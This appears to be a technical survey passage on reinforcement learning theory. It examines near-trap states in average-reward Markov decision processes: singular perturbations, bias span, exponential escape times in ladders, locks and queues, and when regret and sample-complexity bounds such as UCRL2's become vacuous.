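When q reaches 0, the gain of an agent that starts in b and always stays jumps from 1 to 0. Over a finite number of steps T there is no such jump, because the expected total reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(1-(1-q)^t\big) = T - \frac{1-(1-q)^T}{q}.$$

With q = 0.000001 and T = 10,000 this is about 50, or 0.005 per step. The agent has about a 1% chance of escaping at all during that time, and if it does escape it collects about 5,000 on average. Its average reward depends almost entirely on the product qT:

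| qT | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The gain is the limit of the average reward as T goes to infinity with q fixed, so any positive q ends up at the bottom of the table. If q goes to 0 while T stays fixed, the average reward goes to 0. The gain jumps at q = 0 because the limit in T is taken first.

Schweitzer studied this kind of jump in 1968, showing how the long-run behavior of a chain changes when its transition probabilities vary. For a chain with several recurrent classes, his formulas exist if and only if the change neither alters the number of classes nor mixes them. The random policy of the previous section, a two-state chain with p = q = ε/2, is a well-known example of his. Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv use it to introduce the subject in *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*.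 For every positive ε, the chain spends half of its time in each state wherever it starts, but at ε = 0 it never leaves its starting state.

A perturbation is called regular if its effect disappears as it shrinks to zero, and singular if a tiny change can have a large effect. Ejov, Filar and Spieksma (2006), in *Continuity properties of regularly perturbed fundamental matrices*, state Schweitzer's criterion in terms of the number of recurrent classes: a perturbation is regular exactly when this number is the same for all small perturbations as in the limit. In the previous section, the same number determined whether an aperiodic chain's mixing time diverges. The perturbation is therefore singular for the safe policy and regular for the risky one, whose gain, q/(0.1+q), goes smoothly to 0 as q does.

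The same theory accounts for the drop in H. Let P* be the matrix of long-run probabilities, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the share of time that an agent starting in s eventually spends in s′. The bias is the vector of rewards multiplied by the deviation matrix

$$Y = (I-P+P^*)^{-1}-P^*.$$

For the safe policy, with g listed first, this works out as

$$Y = \frac1q\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{ for } q>0, \qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{ for } q=0.$$

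With rewards of 1 in g and 0 in b, the matrix gives a bias of 0 in g and −1/q in b for positive q, but 0 in both states at q = 0. Avrachenkov and colleagues expand such matrices in powers of the perturbation. The expansion is an ordinary power series if the perturbation is regular, but can include negative powers, such as the 1/q here, if it is singular.

### What a large bias span protects against

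The bias span also limits how much an error in the transition probabilities can change the gain. Cho and Meyer (2001), in *Markov chain sensitivity measured by mean first passage times*, bounded the change in a state's long-run probability by using the expected time to reach that state from the others. Their result applies when every state can reach every other, both before and after the change. Ortner (2024), in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes*, derives it from a more general inequality. If the original chain has one recurrent class, then for any changed chain

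$$|\rho-\tilde\rho| \le \tfrac12\,\mathrm{span}(h)\,\|P-\tilde P\|_\infty,$$

where the tilde marks the changed chain, span(h) is the bias span of the original one, and the last factor is the largest sum of absolute changes in any row of the transition matrix.

Suppose the safe policy's chain has q = 0.001, and someone removes the exit from b. The row for b changes by 2q in total, so the inequality limits the change in gain to ½ · (1/q) · 2q = 1. An agent that starts in b loses exactly 1, so the inequality cannot be improved here. If the exit remains but a fault in the "stay" action sends the agent to b once in 10,000 steps, the limit is 0.1 and the actual loss is 0.091.

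At q = 0 the original chain has two recurrent classes, so the inequality no longer applies. A fault of any size would then reduce the gain of an agent in g from 1 to 0, so H = 0 does not mean that errors are harmless. H measures the long-run loss from a small leak only when there is an exit.

Meyer (1994), in *Sensitivity of the Stationary Distribution of a Markov Chain*, describes a related warning sign, a second eigenvalue close to 1. For a chain of moderate size in which every state can reach every other, this means that some long-run probabilities are sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. Under the random policy with p = q = 0.001, the second eigenvalue is 0.998, and raising q alone to 0.002 increases the share of time in g from 50% to 67%. Under the risky policy, the second eigenvalue is 0.899, and the same change increases the share from 1% to 2%.

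The jump can also change which policy is best. Suppose an agent in b can either settle there for a reward of 0.3 per step, with no chance of leaving, or keep trying to leave for no reward, escaping with probability q. At q = 0, settling is optimal. For every positive q, however small, trying has a gain of 1 and settling has a gain of 0.3, so settling loses 0.7 per step in the long run. Abbad, Filar and Bielecki, in *Algorithms for singularly perturbed limiting average Markov control problems*, study a similar situation, in which a small perturbation unites several separate processes into one. Under such perturbations, the relevant policy is one that maximizes the limit of the gain as q shrinks to 0, which may differ from the best policy at q = 0.

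The possibility of escape matters only to an agent with enough time. When q is one in a million, an agent that settles collects 3,000 units over 10,000 steps, while one that keeps trying to escape collects about 50. Trying yields more only after about 760,000 steps. An agent that will run for a day at one step per second takes only 86,400 steps, so it should treat b as a trap.

### What discounting changes

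With a discount factor γ below 1, the jump disappears. Under the safe policy an agent in g has the value 1/(1−γ), and the value of b satisfies

$$V(b) = \gamma q\,V(g) + \gamma(1-q)\,V(b).$$

Solving for V(b) and subtracting it from V(g) gives

$$V(g)-V(b) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma+\gamma q}.$$

As q goes to zero this levels off at 1/(1−γ), which is also its value at q = 0.

| Escape probability q | Value gap, γ = 0.99 | Value gap, γ = 0.999 | Bias span H (no discounting) |
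|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 999 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

In every row with a positive q, the gap approaches H as γ approaches 1. At q = 0, H is 0 but the gap grows without limit. Ejov and colleagues prove a general version of this for a discounted matrix that approaches the fundamental matrix (the deviation matrix plus P*) as the discount factor goes to 1. They show that taking the limits in the discount factor and the perturbation gives the same finite result in either order if and only if the perturbation is regular. In either order, the gap is unbounded for the safe policy and approaches 10 for the risky policy.

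Discounting also limits how many samples the learner needs. When B + H is at most 1/(1−γ), Zurek and Chen prove a bound of order SA(B+H)/((1−γ)²ε²) for the discounted problem, where ε is now an error in discounted value. When B + H is larger, the older general bound of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²) still holds. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds give 400,000 samples for the two-state model at q = 0 and 4 million at q = 0.001. Making q smaller but still positive doesn't change the second figure, so the bound for a near-trap is at most ten times the bound for a true trap.

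The drawback of this stability is that a discounted agent is nearly indifferent to anything far beyond its horizon. Suppose that b has no exit and that staying in g gives a reward of 0.98 per step, while a leaky action gives 1 but causes a fall into b with probability 1/10,000 per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 98 for always staying and 99 for always taking the leaky action. An agent that maximizes discounted reward therefore takes the leaky action at every step and ends up in b permanently after about 10,000 steps on average.

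## Can escape take exponentially long when no single step is unlikely?

Escape can take exponentially long even when every transition probability is 1/3 or 2/3, if the agent is more likely to step away from the exit than towards it. It can take just as long as in the two-state model, where escape is slow because one transition probability, q, is tiny.

### A ladder with a downward drift

Suppose the bad state is the foot of a ladder with n rungs and the good state is the top. At each step the agent climbs one rung with probability 1/3 and slips down one with probability 2/3. At the foot, it stays there with probability 2/3 instead of slipping.

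Let e_k be the expected number of steps to get from rung k − 1 to rung k. From the foot, the agent needs 3 tries on average, so e_1 = 3. On any higher rung, a slip means that the agent must first regain the rung it lost and then try again:

$$e_k = 1 + \tfrac23\,(e_{k-1}+e_k), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad e_k = 3 + 2e_{k-1}.$$

This gives 3, 9, 21, 45 and so on, or 3(2^k − 1) in general. Each rung takes a little more than twice as long as the one below it. Adding up all n rungs gives the expected climb:

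$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 3\,(2^k-1) = 3\,(2^{n+1}-2-n).$$

For 10 rungs that is 6,108 steps, about as long as the wait in the two-state model with q = 0.00016. For 20 rungs it is about 6.3 million steps, or 73 days at one step per second. For 40 rungs it is about 209,000 years.

Levin and Peres derive a formula for any pair of up and down probabilities, which shows how much depends on the direction of the drift:

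| Chance of going up | Expected climb, 10 rungs | Expected climb, 20 rungs |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 27 | 57 |
| 1/2 | 110 | 420 |
| 0.4 | 800 | 49,764 |
| 1/3 | 6,108 | 6,291,390 |

The time to climb the ladder grows in proportion to the number of rungs if the drift is upward, with the square of that number if there is no drift, and exponentially if there is any downward drift. Checking the transition table for tiny probabilities would not reveal the exponential case, because none of its steps is unlikely.

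### Why the mixing time can miss the climb

The mixing time of the 10-rung ladder is at most 108 steps. Suppose one agent starts at the top and another at the foot, and the same coin tosses move both. (An agent at the top that would climb stays where it is.) The upper agent never drops below the lower one, so they must meet by the time the upper agent reaches the foot. The upper agent takes 27 steps on average to get there, so the chance that they have not met after 108 steps is at most 1/4. Once they meet, they move together, and the starting position no longer matters.

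In the long run, the agent is at the foot slightly more than half of the time and at the top once in 2,047 steps on average. As with the risky policy in the two-state model, the chain mixes quickly because nearly all the probability flows toward the foot. Unlike the mixing time, the diameter of 6,108 steps reflects how long the climb takes.

The mixing time becomes exponential when the ladder has two places to drain into. Levin and Peres make this precise with the bottleneck ratio. For a set of states C, it is the chance that a chain which has settled into its stationary distribution μ, and is now in C, leaves C at the next step. The ratio of the whole chain is the smallest such value over all sets with at most half of the stationary weight:

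$$\Phi(C)=\frac{\sum_{x\in C,\;y\notin C}\mu(x)P(x,y)}{\mu(C)},\qquad \Phi_\star=\min_{C:\;\mu(C)\le 1/2}\Phi(C).$$

If every state can reach every other and the chain is aperiodic, then

$$t_{mix}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{4\,\Phi_\star}.$$

For the proof, let the chain start in its stationary distribution, which it then keeps at every step. If it starts in C and is outside C after t steps, it must have left C during at least one of them. So the chance of being outside after t steps, given a start in C, is at most tΦ(C). This chance is an average over the starting states in C, so from at least one of them the chain is in C after t steps with probability at least 1 − tΦ(C). The stationary distribution gives C a probability of at most 1/2, so the total variation distance is at least 1/2 − tΦ(C), which is more than 1/4 for every t below 1/(4Φ(C)).

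For the random policy in the two-state model with p = q = 0.001, the ratio is 0.001 and the bound is 250 steps, while the actual mixing time is 347. The bound is useless for the single ladder because the foot has more than half of the stationary weight, so it does not count as a set C, and the agent leaves the upper rungs easily.

### Two clusters and one weak link

An agent moves between two clusters of 100 states each. At every step it jumps to a random state in its own cluster, possibly the one it is already in. One state in each cluster is a door. If the agent is at the door and draws the door again, it moves to the other cluster's door instead.

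Every possible move has probability 1/100, so crossing is as likely as any other move. Crossing is still rare because the agent has to be in the right one of 100 states and then make the right one of 100 moves. The stationary distribution is uniform, and the bottleneck ratio is 1/10,000. The mixing time is therefore at least 2,500 steps, although a single cluster mixes in one step.

Levin and Peres give an example with larger probabilities. Two n × n grids, each with opposite edges joined, share a single cell. A walker rests half the time and otherwise moves to a random neighbouring cell, so every move has probability at least 1/16. The bottleneck bound is (n² − 1)/2, or about 5,000 steps for two 100 × 100 grids. The true mixing time is of order n² log n.

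These clusters have hundreds or thousands of states, and the bounds are only in the thousands. A single narrow exit makes the delay grow roughly with the number of states or its square. The delay grows exponentially only if the agent is also more likely to move away from the exit than toward it on the way there. Suppose two 10-rung ladders share their top rung, where the agent goes down either side with probability 1/2. One ladder without the shared rung has a bottleneck ratio of 1/(3(2¹⁰ − 1)), so the mixing time is at least 767 steps, although the process has only 21 states. With 20 rungs on each side and 41 states, the mixing time is more than 786,000 steps.

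The climb can be harder to see in a system with many parts. In another of Levin and Peres's examples, a central point is joined to a number of outer points, and joined points must have different colours. At each step, a randomly chosen point gets a random colour that none of its neighbours has. With three colours and 20 outer points, every possible recolouring has a probability of at least 1/42. But the centre can change colour only when all 20 outer points share one colour, and at other times each outer point keeps switching between two colours. Their argument gives a mixing time of at least 2.75 million steps, and each additional outer point more than doubles this bound.

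### A lock with one right sequence

Unlike a slip on the ladder, which loses one rung, a wrong entry on a combination lock erases all progress so far. Tuynman and colleagues use such a lock, adapted from work by Chen and colleagues on reaching a goal at the lowest cost, to prove a lower bound for learning by interacting with an environment.

The process has S states and A actions. In the good state g, every action earns a reward of 1, and with a small probability p the agent falls into b, the first of S − 1 locked states, where rewards are 0. In each locked state, one action moves the agent to the next, or from the last one back to g, and every other action sends it back to b. The agent does not know which of the A^(S − 1) possible action sequences leads back to g.

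An agent that knows the right sequence of actions can return from b in S − 1 steps, so the bias span H is at most S. With 10 states and 4 actions, an agent that picks actions at random is right with probability 1/4 at each step, but it needs about 350,000 steps on average to make nine right picks in a row.

Tuynman and colleagues ask how long a learner must act before it can stop and name a policy whose gain is within ε of the best, with a chance of error below 1/16. They set the entry probability to

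$$p = \frac{16\,\varepsilon}{A^{S-1}},$$

which makes the diameter at least A^(S−1)/(16ε), because the fastest trip from g to any locked state has to wait for a fall. They prove that for any such learner there is a lock on which it needs at least on the order of A^(S−1)/ε steps, if it starts in g and has no simulator.

The argument begins with what a fixed policy can achieve. Let x be the probability that the policy, starting in b, enters the whole sequence without a mistake. In the long run the agent must get out of the lock as often as it falls in, so it visits b at least p/x times for every step in g. Its gain is therefore at most

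$$\frac{1}{1+p/x}.$$

A policy comes within ε of the best gain only if x is at least p/(8ε). Each attempt enters only one sequence, so the values of x for all the possible locks add up to 1. No policy can therefore come within ε for more than 8ε/p locks, which is half of them with this choice of p. With ε = 0.1, picking every action at random gives a gain below 0.39 on every lock, while the best gain is almost 1.

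Suppose a learner stopped within 1/p steps with probability above 7/8 on every lock. An agent has roughly a 37% chance of not falling in that time, so with probability at least 1/8 the learner would stop having seen only state g. Its data would then be the same for every lock, and so would the policy it names. That policy fails on at least half of the locks, so on some lock the learner fails with total probability at least 1/16, which is more than it is allowed. Therefore, on some lock, it must run for more than 1/p steps with probability at least 1/8, and its expected running time is at least 1/(8p), or A^(S−1)/(128ε).

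With 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, H is at most 9, the diameter is above 163,000, and the bound is 20,480 steps. Each additional locked state multiplies the bound by four.

The lock is easy to learn once the agent is inside it. The agent can see which state it is in, so it knows at once when a wrong action has returned it to b, and it can work out the sequence one action at a time. In the 10-state example this takes at most 144 steps, including repeats of the part it already knows. An agent that keeps learning therefore loses fewer than 150 units of reward the first time it falls, and 9 each time after that. A learner with a simulator can find the sequence without falling by sampling each action once in each locked state, which takes 36 samples.

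The exponential time is spent waiting for the agent to fall into a locked state. This wait matters only because the learner has to output a fixed policy that also works in states it has almost never visited. If the policy picks a wrong action in a locked state every time, the agent falls once and never gets out. So the theorem shows a risk of testing a system for a while and then freezing it, more than a problem with learning in general.

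It rules out any guarantee for this task that is polynomial in S, A and H, even if the learner knows H, but it doesn't rule out guarantees in terms of D. Tuynman and colleagues give an algorithm that works without a simulator and needs on the order of SAD²/ε² steps for small ε. They leave open whether one factor of D can be removed.

### A huge diameter that does little harm

The drifting ladder is also a model of a queue, with arriving jobs pushing its length up and finished jobs bringing it down. Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*, point out that even a simple queue with constant arrival and service rates and a limited buffer has a diameter that is exponential in the number of states. (A birth-and-death process is a chain that moves up or down by at most one state at a time.)

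The model is a processor that can hold up to S − 1 jobs. Each job has a deadline, and a job that misses it leaves the queue at a fixed cost. The learner chooses the processor's speed. Running faster uses more energy but lets fewer jobs expire.

As the buffer fills, waiting jobs expire at a higher total rate and, in this model, new jobs arrive more slowly. The downward drift therefore gets stronger with each added job, and the diameter is at least of order S^(S−2). Suppose a single waiting job expires at the same rate as new jobs arrive at an empty queue, and the buffer holds 10 jobs. Even with the processor switched off, the long-run probability of a full buffer is 1 in 11¹⁰, or about 1 in 26 billion, so the diameter of this 11-state process is at least about 26 billion steps.

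Regret bounds that contain the diameter suggest that learning here is hopeless. Anselmi and colleagues analyse a slightly modified version of UCRL2, the algorithm behind the regret bound of Auer and colleagues. It keeps a set of processes that are consistent with the data so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable of them. The modified version also knows which transitions are possible. Its expected regret is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

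$$\sqrt{E_2\,A\,T}\;+\;r_{\max}D^2SA\,\max\{Q_{\max},\,T^{1/4}\}.$$

Here r_max is the largest reward, and Q_max does not depend on T. E₂ depends on the load but not on the buffer size. It is at most 60e^(2κ)(1+κ²)r_max², where κ is the ratio of the arrival rate to the expiry rate. As T grows, the first term dominates, and it contains neither S nor D.

The result depends on three features of the queue:

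- **The long states are rare under every policy.** Running the processor can only shorten the queue, so the queue with the processor off is a worst case for all policies. In the 11-state example it holds at most three jobs 99% of the time. A policy's gain is an average of rewards weighted by how often it visits each state, so the long queues barely affect it.
- **Neighbouring states have similar bias.** One more job changes the bias by at most an amount that grows with the logarithm of the queue length. The queue moves by at most one job per step, so an error in an estimated transition probability costs about the error times this small difference. The usual analysis multiplies it by the diameter.
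- **The visits pile up in a few states.** The learner's uncertainty about a state shrinks as it visits that state. When nearly all visits go to short queues, the total cost of this uncertainty stays the same however large the buffer is.

This does not contradict the lower bound of Auer and colleagues, because the queue is not one of the hard processes for which that bound holds.

However, the new bound is weak as a practical guarantee. Its second term still contains D², and the first term exceeds it only when T is larger than D⁸, which is more than 10⁸³ steps in the 11-state example. The first term is also sensitive to the load. With r_max = 1, the limit on E₂ is about 890 for κ = 1 and about 34 million for κ = 5. Anselmi and colleagues also show that the bias span grows only in proportion to S, so a bound with H in place of D already avoids the enormous factor without requiring such a large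 T.

The ladder shows why H can be so much smaller than the diameter. Suppose the 10-rung ladder has a reward of 1 at one end and 0 everywhere else, and the agent can stay at the rewarding end. The diameter is 6,108 in either case. If the reward is at the top, H is also 6,108, and the foot is nearly a trap. If the reward is at the foot, H is only 27, because the drift carries the agent toward the reward. Similarly, the queue's buffer takes a long time to fill but empties quickly.

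Anselmi and colleagues expect similar results for routing and admission control in queues, where some states are also rare whatever the controller does. The two-state model lacks this property because the policy determines how often the agent is in b.

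## When do regret and sample-size guarantees stop saying anything?

A regret bound is vacuous when it allows the learner to lose all the reward it could have earned. In the two-state model the best gain is 1, so a bound is vacuous when it exceeds the number of steps T. At q = 0.001, the classic bound for the learning algorithm UCRL2 is vacuous for the first 270 billion steps, although a learner that falls into b once loses only about 1,000 steps of reward. Loose proofs explain part of this gap, but for runs shorter than about 1/q steps the problem itself is too hard for a better proof to help.

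### The UCRL2 bound in numbers

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, the journal version of the work by Auer and colleagues, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\,\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

At each step, the error in UCRL2's estimate of where an action leads adds at most the size of that error times the range of the bias to the regret. This range is at most D in the favourable process that UCRL2 plans for. After N tries of an action in a state, the error is of order √(S/N). Adding up 1/√N over all steps gives at most a multiple of √(SAT), so the bound on the total is of order D · √S · √(SAT), or DS√(AT).

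The bound falls below T once T exceeds 1,156 · D²S²A · ln(T/δ). With S = A = 2 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Escape probability q | Diameter D | Steps until the bound falls below T | At one step per second | Reward lost in one fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 211 days | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 72 years | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 8,600 years | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 13 billion years | 1,000,000 |

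The waiting time grows with the square of D, while the cost of a fall grows only in proportion to D.

A regret bound below T is also a very weak guarantee. At D = 1,000, the sample-size version of the theorem needs about 6.3 × 10¹³ steps to guarantee an average loss of at most 0.1 per step, which would take about two million years at one step per second.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only with the logarithm of T. Its main term is 1,156 · D²S²A · ln(T)/g, where g is the gap in gain between the best policy and the next best. In the two-state model at q = 0.001, this gap is 0.99, about as large as it can be. Even so, the main term falls below T only after 2.4 × 10¹¹ steps, almost as late as the square-root bound, because both thresholds contain the factor D². After 10¹⁵ steps, the logarithmic bound allows a loss of 0.03% of the reward, compared with 1.9% for the square-root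 bound.

### What a fall costs

A learner that starts in g, repeats one action until its first fall, and then always uses the other action in g will fall at most once. It therefore loses at most 1/q units of reward on average, however long it runs. At q = 0.001 and T = 10¹², that is 1,000 units, while the UCRL2 bound permits a loss of about 5 × 10¹¹.

The rule works only because one of the two actions is perfectly safe. UCRL2 does not assume this and could do much worse. It can treat both actions as equally good as long as its data are consistent with a fall probability of zero, and its confidence interval for the risky action excludes zero only after about 13,000 tries. If UCRL2 took the risky action every time until then, it would fall about 1,300 times and lose about 1.3 million units of reward. That is far more than 1,000 units, but it is still 200,000 times smaller than the number of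 steps for which the bound is vacuous.

For short runs, however, no learner can do well. An agent that falls at the start of a run of T steps loses on average about 63% of the reward it could have earned if T = 1/q, and 95% if T = 0.1/q. Averaged over the two copies of the model with swapped action labels, any learner has at least a 49% chance of falling within the first 44 steps. At q = 0.001 and T = 1,000, it therefore loses at least 300 of the 1,000 available units in one of the copies. At q = 0.000001, the unavoidable loss is about 32% of the reward for a run of a million steps and 48% for a run of 100,000.

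Any valid guarantee that covers both copies must allow for these losses. Beyond 1/q steps, the unavoidable loss in this model quickly becomes a small share of the total, falling to about 0.5% after 100/q steps. It therefore can't explain why a guarantee is still vacuous at that point.

### Loose proofs and hard problems

A lower bound can help to separate the two causes, because it gives a loss that no algorithm can avoid. Jaksch and colleagues prove one for processes with at least 10 states and 10 actions, a diameter of at least 20 log_A S, and runs of at least DSA steps. For every algorithm there is such a process on which its expected regret is at least

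$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

Their hard case resembles the two-state model, except that the difficulty is in getting out of b. Every action in g leads to b with the same small probability q. Every action in b leads back to g with probability q, except one, which succeeds with probability q + η. The learner does not know which action is better and has many copies of b to search. It needs on the order of q/η² tries of each action in each copy to detect the difference, so a run of T steps is too short if η is about √(SAq/T). Missing the better action loses about η/(4q) per step, so the loss over T steps is on the order of √(SAT/q), where 1/q is proportional to D.

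This proof covers only runs of at least DSA steps, so it gives no lower bound on a learner's loss when T is below 1/q. For the runs it does cover, the lower bound is never more than 1.5% of T. The two-copy argument fills this gap because it applies to short runs and to falls that the agent can't quickly undo.

For longer runs, the lower bound shows how loose the UCRL2 bound may be. With S = A = 10, D = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the UCRL2 bound falls below T after about 4 × 10¹³ steps. At that point the lower bound is 30 million units, 1.3 million times smaller. That ratio is the product of about 2,270 from the constants 34 and 0.015, 100 from the extra √(DS) in the upper bound, and about 6 from the logarithm.

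The extra √D comes from bounding the effect of every estimation error by the full range of the bias. From b, the next state's bias is 1/q higher than b's with probability q and equal to b's otherwise. The standard deviation is about √(1/q), or 32 at q = 0.001, while the range is 1,000. The average over many samples therefore varies much less than the range suggests. Later analyses use the variance, and several reduce the bound to order S√(DAT), as Boone and Zhang (2024) report in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*.

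Bartlett and Tewari stated a lower bound that turned out to be too strong, in which some processes force a regret of order √(SAT) times the one-way diameter, rather than times its square root. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) pointed out that the proof does not hold and that the statement should count as a conjecture. The proof sketch adds up the losses from T/δ′ tries, where δ′ is a small probability, but only T tries fit into a run of T steps. Boone and Zhang's upper bound also contradicts the conjecture for large diameters and long enough runs.

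### Replacing the diameter with the bias span

Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm REGAL has a regret bound of order HS√(AT), provided the learner knows an upper bound on H. For a learner without such a bound, they give a version that guesses how long to keep each policy and doubles the guess when it proves too short. Its regret bound has an extra factor of √S. Replacing D with H can greatly tighten the bound in some processes, such as the queue with the enormous diameter, but not in the two-state model, where D and H both equal 1/q for every positive q up to 0.1.

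The best possible regret is of order √(HSAT), up to logarithms. Boone and Zhang achieve it with a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no prior knowledge of H. Like UCRL2, the algorithm plans for a favourable process, but it also estimates the bias from the data, discards plans whose bias is inconsistent with these estimates, and limits how much an optimistic guess about the next state can raise the value of an action.

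If only this leading term counted, the guarantee would be nearly ideal for the two-state model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √(HSAT) falls below T after SAH steps, which is 4,000 at q = 0.001. This is only four times the number of steps after which a fall no longer loses most of the reward.

The full theorem requires T to be at least c⁵ for processes with a bias span of at most c, because the algorithm searches only bias functions with a span of at most T^(1/5). This is 10¹⁵ steps at q = 0.001, about 3,700 times as many as the UCRL2 bound takes to fall below T, and 10³⁰ steps at q = 0.000001. In the two-state model, the UCRL2 bound becomes informative before the theorem applies whenever H is above about 60.

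The theorem also has a second term, of order

$$c\,S^{5/2}A^{3/2}\,T^{9/20}\,\ln^2(SAT/\delta).$$

The lower-order term grows only slightly more slowly than √T. With the hidden constants set to 1, c = 1,000 and T = 10¹⁵, it is about 11,000 times as large as the leading term and equals 14% of T. The leading term overtakes it only after about 10¹²² steps. Boone and Zhang's theorem settles how regret grows in the long run but gives no useful number for a near-trap.

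Model-free algorithms avoid estimating the transition probabilities and store only a table of values or a policy, which saves memory. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. For weakly communicating processes, and given an upper bound on H, its regret is of order

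$$H\,(SA)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The algorithm replaces the undiscounted problem with a discounted one. This can add regret of up to H divided by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), at every step, so the bound is vacuous until the horizon exceeds H. But a longer horizon slows learning, and the best compromise grows the horizon only with the cube root of T. In the two-state model, the algorithm needs a run of about 1.2 × 10¹¹ steps to reach a horizon of 1,000 steps. The exponent 2/3 is especially harmful near a trap because the run length needed for a non-vacuous bound grows with the cube of H.

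The table compares these bounds for the two-state model by their leading terms, without constants or logarithms.

| Guarantee | Main conditions | Steps until it falls below T, q = 0.001 | Same, q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2, DS√(AT) | Finite D | 8 × 10⁶ | 8 × 10¹² |
| REGAL, HS√(AT) | Weakly communicating, known bound on H | 8 × 10⁶ | 8 × 10¹² |
| Boone and Zhang, √(HSAT) | Weakly communicating, T ≥ H⁵ | 4,000, but applies from 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁶, but applies from 10³⁰ |
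| Wei and colleagues, H(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Weakly communicating, known bound on H | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Point below which a fall costs most of the reward | None | 1,000 | 10⁶ |

All the figures grow without limit as q approaches 0. At q = 0 the model is no longer weakly communicating, so none of these guarantees applies.

### Sample sizes with a simulator

A sample-size guarantee has no number of steps to exceed. It becomes useless when the number of samples it requires is beyond any budget, or when its assumptions fail. For learners with a simulator, the standard result is that on the order of

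$$\frac{SA\,t_{mix}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough to find a policy within ε of the best gain, where t_mix is the uniform mixing time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving ε^{-2} Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, attribute this result to several papers, including those of Wang and colleagues and of Zurek and Chen, and describe it as the best possible order.

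With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two-state model needs about 550,000 samples at q = 0.001 and 550 million at q = 0.000001. Replacing t_mix with H, as in Zurek and Chen's bound for weakly communicating processes, lowers these to 400,000 and 400 million. These requirements assume a simulator, which does not have to wait for the agent to leave b, and they grow in proportion to 1/q. The regret bounds need runs that grow with the square or cube of 1/q.

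All of these methods estimate the process and then plan with the estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that Q-learning can reach the same ε⁻² dependence. Earlier guarantees, which assumed that the process is unichain, required on the order of ε⁻⁹ or ε⁻⁶ samples. To their knowledge, Chen and colleagues are the first to prove the ε⁻² rate without assuming that each update shrinks the error in the estimates by a fixed factor. Their algorithm applies Q-learning to the lazy version of the process, which stays in its current state half of the time.

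They assume that some reference state is reachable from every state under every deterministic policy. In the two-state model, g has this property for every positive q. At q = 0 no state has it, because the agent can't leave b and an agent that always stays never leaves g. The constant K in their theorem is the largest expected time to reach the reference state, over all policies and starting points. For q up to 0.1 it is 1/q. The number of rounds, each with one sample for every pair of state and action, must be at least of order

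$$\frac{2^{6K}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. At q = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is more than 10²⁰. At q = 0.001, the factor 2⁶ᴷ alone is about 10¹⁸⁰⁶.

These numbers come from the proof and don't measure how hard the problem is. Chen and colleagues show that each update of the lazy process shrinks the error by a fixed factor under a specially constructed measure. For K = 10, they can guarantee a reduction of only 0.0009% per update. In the two-state model with q = 0.1, each update actually reduces the span of the error by at least 5%, before sampling noise. Their experiment also gives no sign of such long delays. In a four-state process with K = 20/3, for which 2⁶ᴷ is about 10¹², the average error over ten runs fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. They leave improving the dependence on K to future work.

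For a fixed process, the bound improves from ε⁻⁹ to ε⁻². But if q shrinks while ε stays fixed, the factor that the ε⁻² notation omits dominates the bound. This also happens in the version for learning from a single trajectory, where the factor is 2⁸ᴷ or 2⁶ᴷ depending on the variant.

### Constants that ignore harmless states

Jaksch and colleagues' bound depends on the transitions but not on the rewards, so it is the same even for a process that gives the maximum reward everywhere, where no learner can have any regret. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) corrects this by counting the reward that the agent misses on a trip instead of the number of steps. At each step, the agent misses the difference between the maximum reward and the reward it receives. The constant is the total missed between the worst pair of states when the agent takes the route that misses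 the least. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) presents the same constant as a replacement for D in the regret bounds of UCRL2 and similar algorithms.

In the two-state model, the expected hitting cost from g to b is zero, because every step in g has a reward of 1. From b to g it is 1/q. If q = 0.1 and the risky action leads to b only once in a million steps, the diameter D is a million, while the maximum expected hitting cost is 10. Replacing D with this constant makes the UCRL2 bound fall below T after 1.8 × 10⁷ steps instead of 4 × 10¹⁷. If instead the risky action leads to b once in ten steps and q is one in a million, both constants equal a million. The maximum expected hitting cost therefore stays small when a bad state is hard to reach, but not when it is hard to leave.

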